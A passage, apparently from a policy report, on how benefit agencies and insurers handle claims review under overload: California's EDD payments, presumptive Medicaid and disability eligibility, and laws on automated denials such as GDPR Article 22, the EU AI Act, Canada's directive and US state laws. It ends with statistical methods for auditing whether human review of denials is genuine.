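These estimates cover money that states paid out, so they don't show how likely a claim still in the queue is to be valid. Fraud also varied between programmes. In California, about $20 billion, or 11 percent of benefits, was probably fraudulent. The vast majority of it was in a new federal programme for self-employed people and others outside ordinary unemployment insurance, according to EDD's *Employment Development Department Issues Unemployment Insurance Program Updates* (2022). A single threshold for both programmes would probably have been too strict for one or too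 lax for the other.

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), which advises California's legislature, reports that EDD gave workers no warning before it stopped payments on 1.1 million claims flagged for fraud, and that more than 600,000 people with legitimate claims later unfroze their accounts. If about 55 percent of the flagged claims were legitimate, freezing them all was better than paying them all only if a wrongful payment did at least 1.2 times as much harm as a wrongful freeze. That is possible, because a fake claim could draw thousands of dollars before anyone noticed. But the legitimate claimants went weeks without payments, and warning them first might have shortened the gap.

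### Paying first and checking later in California

On 20 March 2020, a state official told EDD to pay claims without determining whether people were able and available to work. EDD kept its identity checks but went further than the order by suspending most other eligibility decisions. The State Auditor concluded that without this step the backlog would have been even larger and payments almost certainly slower.

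By December, EDD's system had flagged about 12.7 million unresolved eligibility issues affecting up to 2.4 million people. EDD took 30 minutes on average to resolve one. Resolving even half of them would have taken over 3 million hours, a year of full-time work for about 1,600 people, though an EDD manager said many would need little work. The US Department of Labor ordered the state to resume the checks, which federal rules had always required.

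EDD hired the consulting firm Accenture to sort the postponed cases by their risk of ineligibility, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2020-128/628.1 Recommendation 8 Responses*. It also planned to train a contractor's staff in eight groups, each on selected types of case. The auditor's *Report 2020-128/628.1 Recommendation 11 Responses* records that EDD finished on 30 April 2023, more than three years after it suspended the checks. State law gives EDD two years to demand repayment when there was no fraud, so it had probably lost that right for some of the earliest payments.

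A second suspension achieved much less. Claimants must normally confirm every two weeks that they are still eligible. To relieve its overloaded website, EDD paid nearly 1.7 million people more than $5.5 billion without this step for eight weeks in spring 2020. EDD's director soon reported that traffic had not fallen, because many people confirmed anyway, and recommended ending the suspension early. The official in charge continued it, partly because she feared that conflicting messages would damage EDD's credibility. EDD then asked everyone affected to confirm those weeks retroactively, and about a third had not done so by late November.

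California's later "pay now" programme was narrower. It began in July 2021, after a lawsuit led EDD to agree to pay existing claimants while it investigated their eligibility, and it covered people who had received at least one payment and had then waited more than two weeks. That June, about 120,000 existing claimants had waited more than 21 days for EDD to resolve an eligibility question, according to KTVU's *California EDD can't freeze unemployment checks, must 'pay now' during eligibility investigations*. ABC7 News' *California EDD adopts 'pay now' policy* (2021) quotes EDD's director as saying that many of those waiting had cleared fraud filters and verified their identity, which makes entitlement more likely.

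The conditional payment program reached more than 455,000 people in 2021, according to EDD's *2021 Year in Review*, which does not report how many later proved ineligible. EDD found that $8.9 billion in benefits from 2020 and 2021 went to people it judged ineligible after asking them to verify information. That total isn't specific to conditional payments, and EDD said the cause was not necessarily fraud.

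EDD's *Notice of Conditional Payment Pending Eligibility Review* (2023) warns claimants that they may have to repay the money if they are found ineligible. It also says that EDD may find them ineligible if they don't respond to a request for information. Provisional approval can therefore end months later in a procedural denial that leaves the claimant in debt.

### Presumptive Medicaid and disability payments

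US hospitals can immediately enrol patients who appear to qualify for Medicaid, under a policy called hospital presumptive eligibility. According to CMS (2014), states cannot require a full application first, but patients must file one for the cover to continue. In Maryland, the temporary cover lasts at most 60 days, and a patient can have it once in 12 months. Medicaid pays the hospital even if the patient turns out to be ineligible, according to CLASP (2022), an anti-poverty group.

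The Foundation for Government Accountability's *Hospital Presumptive Eligibility Results in Massive Medicaid Fraud, New Study Shows* argues that hospitals enrol far too many people this way. The foundation, a conservative advocacy group, found that only 30 percent of those enrolled in 2018 were later verified as eligible. But the other 70 percent include people who never finished an application, some of whom may have qualified, so the figure does not measure fraud. Even if only 30 percent were entitled, temporary cover would pass the break-even test if a wrongful approval did less than about 43 percent as much harm as a wrongful refusal, which seems plausible for someone who needs urgent treatment.

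Disability payments have a stricter test. People who apply for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for disabled, blind or older people with little money, can receive up to six months of payments before a final decision. The evidence must show a "high degree of probability" that they meet the definition of disability, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Medical Denial Rates for Presumptive Disability Determinations* (2015). Federal law generally lets applicants keep the money if examiners later decide they are not disabled.

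The break-even rule helps explain the difference. If six months of payments came to $5,400, none of it could be recovered, and h were still $3,000, the chance of entitlement would have to exceed 64 percent.

### When claimants have to repay

In August 2020 EDD told Sam, a San Francisco arborist, that he qualified for a federal extension of his unemployment benefits and that it had filed for him automatically. He said EDD then approved his eligibility at a virtual hearing. EDD paid him benefits going back to January 2020 in instalments of $4,000, according to the public radio station NSPR (2022). The money let him care for his mother, who had cancer. But he had no documents to prove that he had lost pay because of the pandemic, and claimants whom EDD finds ineligible may have to repay what they received.

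EDD's *FAQ Benefit Overpayments* says the agency recovers an overpayment by taking 25 percent of a person's later weekly benefits if there was no fraud, and 100 percent if there was. EDD can waive the debt in some cases, including for financial hardship. The federal Social Security Administration has been harsher. In March 2025 it announced it would withhold people's entire monthly benefit to recover new overpayments, then lowered the standard rate to 50 percent weeks later, according to the Empire Justice Center.

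L should include this hardship. In the earlier example, the agency recovered $600 of the $1,200 it had paid by mistake. If repaying that $600 pushes the household into arrears and causes another $900 of harm, L rises from $600 to $1,500 and the threshold from one in six to one in three. If the agency let the household keep the money, L would be $1,200 and the threshold 29 percent. Waiving the debt does less harm here than collecting it, but an agency that always waived debts would give people less reason to report changes in their income.

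### Capping reviewers' hours

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes a different way to protect review from overload. An institution would cap its reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week, and carry unfinished cases over to the next week. Each person with a verified identity could submit a certain number of items per period. They could submit extra items, or unusually long or complex ones, only at a cost to themselves. Software would estimate complexity by counting features such as pages and references.

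Naito's example of such a burden is waiting in an office. The base wait might be two hours per item, so an item that scored eight times the normal limit would require 16 hours. Naito chose time over money because a fee high enough to deter wealthy submitters would exclude others. He uses the waiting room only to show that a system could meet his requirements, and does not recommend it as it stands.

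The cap keeps reviewers within the set hours, so they can give every case they open a proper review. But Naito proves that the backlog grows without limit if the work admitted exceeds the cap on average. In the invented agency's surge, 6,400 cases a week need 2,133 hours of review, and the reviewers have 1,200. After four weeks, a new case would wait about three weeks for a review. If the deadline were seven days and the default outcome were refusal, the agency would deny cases without reviewing them, even though the cap prevented nominal review.

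The allowance would do little about a surge caused by layoffs, because thousands of people would each file a single claim. The complexity score could make things worse for high-risk cases, since someone with a long medical history tends to have a long file. Naito acknowledges that waiting would be hardest on disabled people, people in remote areas and people in poor countries. He suggests maximum waits and hardship waivers, with quotas or lotteries if controlling the queue would require waits that are too long.

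Naito wrote the proposal for patent offices, courts and academic journals, where one person using AI can produce many submissions. Among the institutions discussed earlier, it would best suit those that receive many submissions from a few senders, such as credit bureaus that deal with credit-repair companies.

He also argues that an overloaded institution rations review whether or not it admits doing so, because reviewers hurry and nobody records what they skip. This is a good argument for the cap but a weaker one for making claimants wait in an office. In his simulations, overload came a median of three years later under the full design than when the institution only strengthened review, for example by hiring. If submitters learned to evade the complexity score within about six years, the full design did better in fewer than half of the runs. The growth rates are assumptions, and no institution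 has tried the full design.

A benefits agency could adopt the cap on weekly review hours and, once reviewers had used them up, provisionally pay the claims that passed the break-even test instead of holding them for review. The payer, rather than the claimant, would then bear most of the cost of the delay.

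## Legal rules on human review and how to check compliance

Laws on automated denials usually require a person to take part in the decision or be available afterwards. Few specify how much time or information that person needs, so an institution may be able to comply through nominal review. A benefits agency that caps its reviewers' hours and pays overdue claims provisionally does more than most laws require.

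### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. It applies with or without AI, so it could well cover a timer that closes a benefits case. An institution may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

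Under each exception, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the outcome. But this right helps people only after they are denied, and only if they use it. If a lender relying on the contract exception has software refuse 10,000 applicants and 300 object, no human reviews the other 9,700 denials, which are lawful as long as the exception holds.

The word "solely" seemed to leave another gap, because one company could produce a score and another could act on it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

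According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise OQ could not have found out how the score worked, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it and the bank would generally not have known. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it.

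The same reasoning might apply to an insurer whose doctors follow the software's recommendation in almost every case. But the judgment involved two separate companies, and a court could decide differently when the doctor signs off within a single insurer.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22's test of when automation is "necessary" for a contract. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation just because its business model depends on it. She works for European Digital Rights, which campaigns against the change. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) adds in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that violations may become harder to prove if companies have to document less.

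These changes are not yet law, so the existing Article 22 still applies in December 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position.

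### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The AI Act will add duties for benefit and credit systems that count as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. An agency or lender that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to decide each case, and it sets no minimum review time.

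The Act also lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, including the system's role in it. The explanation might show that nobody read the file, but only people who ask will receive one.

The EU planned to apply the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026. On 29 June 2026 it adopted amendments that postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so people probably can't rely on it before then either.

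Even then, many unreviewed denials will fall outside the Act. It does not treat software that only carries out rules written by people as AI, so it would not cover a completeness check. Bank of America's filter, which used three fraud indicators, might not have been covered either.

### Canada's impact levels

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, based on how serious a decision's effects are, how long they last and whether they can be reversed. A person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, but software may decide alone at the two lower ones.

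This is close to the claimant's sense of "high-risk", but the level applies to the whole system, not to each case. If a department places a travel-refund scheme at a lower level because most refunds are small, software may refuse a refund to someone who needs the money to reach a dialysis clinic. The department would need a separate rule to route that case to human review. The directive also does not cover provincial programmes or private insurers.

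### American lenders and federal agencies

American lenders generally have 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses must give its specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If the stated reason is low income, an applicant may realise that the lender misread a payslip. But no person has to review the refusal, and software can both make the decision and write the reason.

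An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office set minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies had a year to adopt the practices, which include testing before use, human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. Senior officials can waive the practices in some cases. The memorandum does not govern how states run their own benefit programmes or how private insurers handle claims.

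### MACPAC's four recommendations

In Medicaid managed care, a federal rule requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision that refuses or reduces a service. The wording suggests that a human must decide, but the rule doesn't mention automation, and nobody MACPAC interviewed identified it as clear guidance on the subject. There is no equivalent rule where states pay providers directly.

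On 7 May 2026 the commission voted 17–0 for each of four recommendations. It wants CMS to issue guidance that, in managed care, software alone may not refuse or reduce care and each such decision must rest on the patient's individual needs. It also wants CMS to extend the qualified-person requirement to programmes where states pay directly. These two recommendations cover only decisions about medical necessity, so software could still refuse an incomplete request.

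The other two recommendations would help states find out how plans use automation. CMS would show states how to use their existing oversight powers to examine it. For instance, a state that inspects a new plan before it opens could ask for a demonstration of the plan's software and interview the staff who use it. States would also rewrite their contracts to make plans disclose their use of automation, including how they test and supervise it.

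MACPAC can only advise, and its first two recommendations might change little because the plans it interviewed said they already have people review every denial on medical grounds. New guidance would make that duty clearer and could lead other plans to comply, but it would not give reviewers more time.

Medicare Advantage plans already have more explicit guidance. CMS has told them since 2024 that software may assist with a decision but may not refuse cover on the basis of a prediction alone. An insurer that stopped paying for every patient's nursing care on the median predicted day would therefore break the rules. Ziegler argues that CMS has focused too much on the procedures insurers follow before a decision and too little on enforcement. She wants insurers to disclose more data about their denials and write more specific denial letters.

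### State laws on insurance denials

By December 2025 seven states had passed laws on automation in prior authorization by commercial health plans. The table follows MACPAC's summary of them.

| State and law | Rule on denials | Audits and published data |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A licensed provider must review each denial individually | None listed |
| California, SB 1120 | A licensed, clinically competent provider must decide, and any software must use the patient's own clinical information | Audits on request |
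| Illinois, HB 2472 | A qualified clinician must review appeals against automated denials | None listed |
| Indiana, SB 480 | Reviewing companies must explain denials | Approval and denial statistics |
| Maryland, HB 820 | AI may not deny, delay or change care | Audits, and accuracy reviews every quarter |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | A physician or clinical peer must make every adverse decision | Audits, public disclosure of AI use, and yearly figures on requests, denials and appeals |
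| Texas, SB 815 | Software may not make adverse decisions | Audits |

California's law took effect in January 2025 and Arizona's in July 2026. Arizona's requirement of individual review seems the hardest to reconcile with signing denials in batches. The Illinois rule, as summarised in the table, would catch a mistake only if the patient appealed.

The laws also define automation differently. Those in California, Illinois and Texas cover rules-based tools, but those in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI. Cigna's PxDx system, which matches codes against a list, might therefore count as automation in California but not in Arizona.

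State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, even if an insurer handles the paperwork. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws, and an executive order directs federal officials to act against any such laws they consider onerous.

### Whether a duty of human review can work

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security that makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems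 and avoid responsibility for the harm.

A promise of human review could increase wrongful denials if an agency would not have adopted the software without it. Suppose the software proposes denying 1,000 valid claims, and hurried reviewers catch 200 of the mistakes. Review has prevented 200 wrongful denials compared with using the software alone, but 800 remain. If staff would have wrongly denied 500 of those claims without the software, the promise has led to 300 more wrongful denials.

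Green would put the burden on the institution instead of the individual reviewer. An agency would first have to justify using the software and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. An agency could hardly do this during a surge, so it would need approval for its emergency procedures in advance.

Defenders of human review can reply that a law could specify the time, authority and evidence a reviewer needs. Some of the failures described earlier occurred because reviewers lacked authority or evidence. The student-loan reviewers could not approve most claims, and the Cigna doctors relied on basic claim information. European data-protection regulators have already said that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change a decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

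Regulators could turn the time requirement into a limit on denials. The invented benefits agency has time for 3,600 proper reviews a week, so it could deny at most 3,600 claims a week. It would have to approve the remaining claims, pay them provisionally or leave them pending. This would prevent the agency from responding to a surge by denying claims faster than its staff can properly review them.

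Green's objection still applies, because a reviewer with 20 minutes, full authority and a complete file can defer to the software anyway. The Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) quotes him telling the Financial Times that human overseers "are on a tight schedule", but more time would solve only part of the problem. An agency therefore has to measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

### Time spent per denial

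An auditor can begin without any record of how long each review took. If a reviewer signed 400 denials in a 40-hour week, the average was at most six minutes. If a proper review of those files takes at least ten minutes, the reviewer could have completed no more than 240, so at least 160 were nominal. In general:

fewest possible nominal reviews = denials signed − hours worked / shortest proper review time

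The check on the Cigna doctor who rejected 121,000 claims in two months used the same approach. The result is a minimum, because the doctor may also have spent time on approvals, meetings and breaks.

An auditor can learn more from detailed logs, but the average review time can be misleading. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of 40 files and 90 minutes on each of another ten, the average is more than 18 minutes. The auditor should count the reviews that were implausibly short for the length and type of file.

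Review time is an unreliable measure of whether a review was genuine. A reviewer may need only a short time if a nurse has already studied the record and written a good summary, and a long review may mean only that the reviewer left the file open while doing something else. If managers announce a ten-minute minimum, some staff will keep files open for ten minutes without reading them.

### Denials near deadlines and in long queues

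An auditor can also compare the denial rate on the last permitted day with the rate on earlier days. Suppose an agency denies 20 percent of the 4,000 claims it decides early and 40 percent of the 1,000 it decides on the last day. If the late claims were similar to the early ones, denying them at the early rate would have meant 200 denials instead of 400.

The other 200 denials might have an innocent explanation, since difficult claims take longer and a fair reviewer may wait until the last day for a missing document. A change in the deadline can help distinguish the explanations. When Medicaid managed care plans had to start deciding in 7 days instead of 14, denials caused by the time limit should have moved from around day 14 to around day 7. But if plans also began refusing requests because doctors had less time to send documents, those denials would move too.

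The auditor can next compare the denial rate with the length of the queue. If an agency denies 25 percent of claims when few are waiting and 35 percent when many are, its reviewers may be checking claims less carefully when they are busy. But a surge in claims can also bring in claimants who are less likely to qualify. The auditor can reduce this problem by looking only at claims filed before the surge, and comparing those decided before the queue grew with those decided afterwards. The claims decided later may still be the harder ones, so the auditor should compare claims of the same type and complexity.

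A steady denial rate doesn't prove that review is careful. Suppose 700 of 1,000 claimants are entitled, and careful reviewers deny the other 300. In a surge, the same reviewers might deny 100 valid claims and approve 100 invalid ones. They would still deny 30 percent of claims, but a third of those denials would be wrong.

### How often reviewers disagree with the software

If reviewers accept 99.9 percent of proposed denials, they may be signing without reading, or the software may rarely be wrong. The disagreement rate alone can't tell the two apart. Leaving aside cases where a reviewer wrongly overturns a correct proposal:

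disagreement rate = share of proposed denials that are wrong × share of those mistakes that reviewers catch

If reviewers overturn 4 percent of proposals, it could be that 5 percent are wrong and reviewers catch four in five of the mistakes, or that 40 percent are wrong and they catch one in ten.

An auditor can measure the catch rate directly by planting test files in the queue. The files could be old cases with well-established answers, changed so that staff don't recognise them, each with a wrong proposed denial. If reviewers correct 35 of 50, they catch about 70 percent, give or take 13 percentage points. The agency must keep the test files separate from live claims so that no real person receives a denial.

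The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones, because obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are. The test also works badly if reviewers can tell which files are planted. An agency should not set a target for how often reviewers disagree with the software, because staff could meet it by overturning proposals at random.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

The most direct test of accuracy is the blind re-review suggested earlier for WISeR. The random sample should include approvals as well as denials, because reviewers who know that every file was denied are not blind to the outcome.

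If s is the share of sampled denials that the new reviewers find wrongful and n is the number of denials in the sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

Suppose the sample contains 400 denials and 10 percent were wrongful. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or about 2.9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 7.1 and 12.9 percent. If the agency issued 50,000 denials that year, between about 3,550 and 6,450 were wrongful.

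Re-reading 400 files at 20 minutes each takes about 133 hours, roughly a ninth of the invented agency's weekly reviewing time. A national agency with a million denials would need a sample of almost the same size for the same precision. Halving the margin of error to about 1.5 points would take four times as many files, or 1,600.

A sample that is large enough overall may be too small for a particular group. If only 40 of the 400 files involve claimants who need an interpreter, a rate of 10 percent in that group has a margin of error of about 9 points. The auditor should draw extra files from small groups and from high-risk cases. Changes over time are also easy to misread. If the share of wrongful denials rises from 10 percent in one sample of 400 to 14 percent in the next, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.5 points, so chance alone could explain the rise.

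If the reviewers find no wrongful denials among 400, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent, or 375 of the 50,000.

The margin of error covers only the chance variation in which files are sampled. Suppose 6 percent of denials are wrongful, but the new reviewers miss a fifth of those and mistakenly call 5 percent of the correct denials wrongful. They will report a rate of about 9.5 percent, and a larger sample won't correct that error. Having two people assess each file separately, with a third to settle disagreements, should help.

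Procedural denials also need the follow-up with claimants described earlier, because a second reader of the same incomplete file can't tell whether the person was entitled. The sample must cover every way a claim can fail. If the agency records some expired cases as "withdrawn" rather than "denied", a sample of denials will miss them.

Reviewing denials a second time does not show whether anyone read the files the first time, because staff may have signed correct denials without reading them. An auditor who finds few wrongful denials but reviews lasting a few seconds should conclude that the software is performing well but staff are not checking its decisions. The agency would then have little protection if a recession or a coding error made the software less accurate.

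### Data that institutions do not have to report

Most of these tests depend on data that current reporting rules do not require. States' annual reports on Medicaid managed care include each plan's denials and appeals, but federal policy does not require states to report on automation, according to MACPAC. The 2024 federal rule on prior authorization requires plans to publish approval and denial rates and the time between a request and a decision. Those figures do not show how long a reviewer spent on a request, so a ten-second review on the sixth day looks the same as an hour-long review by a doctor that day.

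A state could fill the gap by using its contracts to require Medicaid plans to record, for each decision, the deadline, the number of cases waiting, the software's proposed decision, the times the reviewer opened and closed the file, and the reviewer's decision. The state could choose the random sample of files itself so that plans could not leave out embarrassing ones.

The plan would also have to keep these records long enough for someone to use them. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a case like Cigna's refusal of the vitamin D test, which an outside reviewer overturned seven months after the test.
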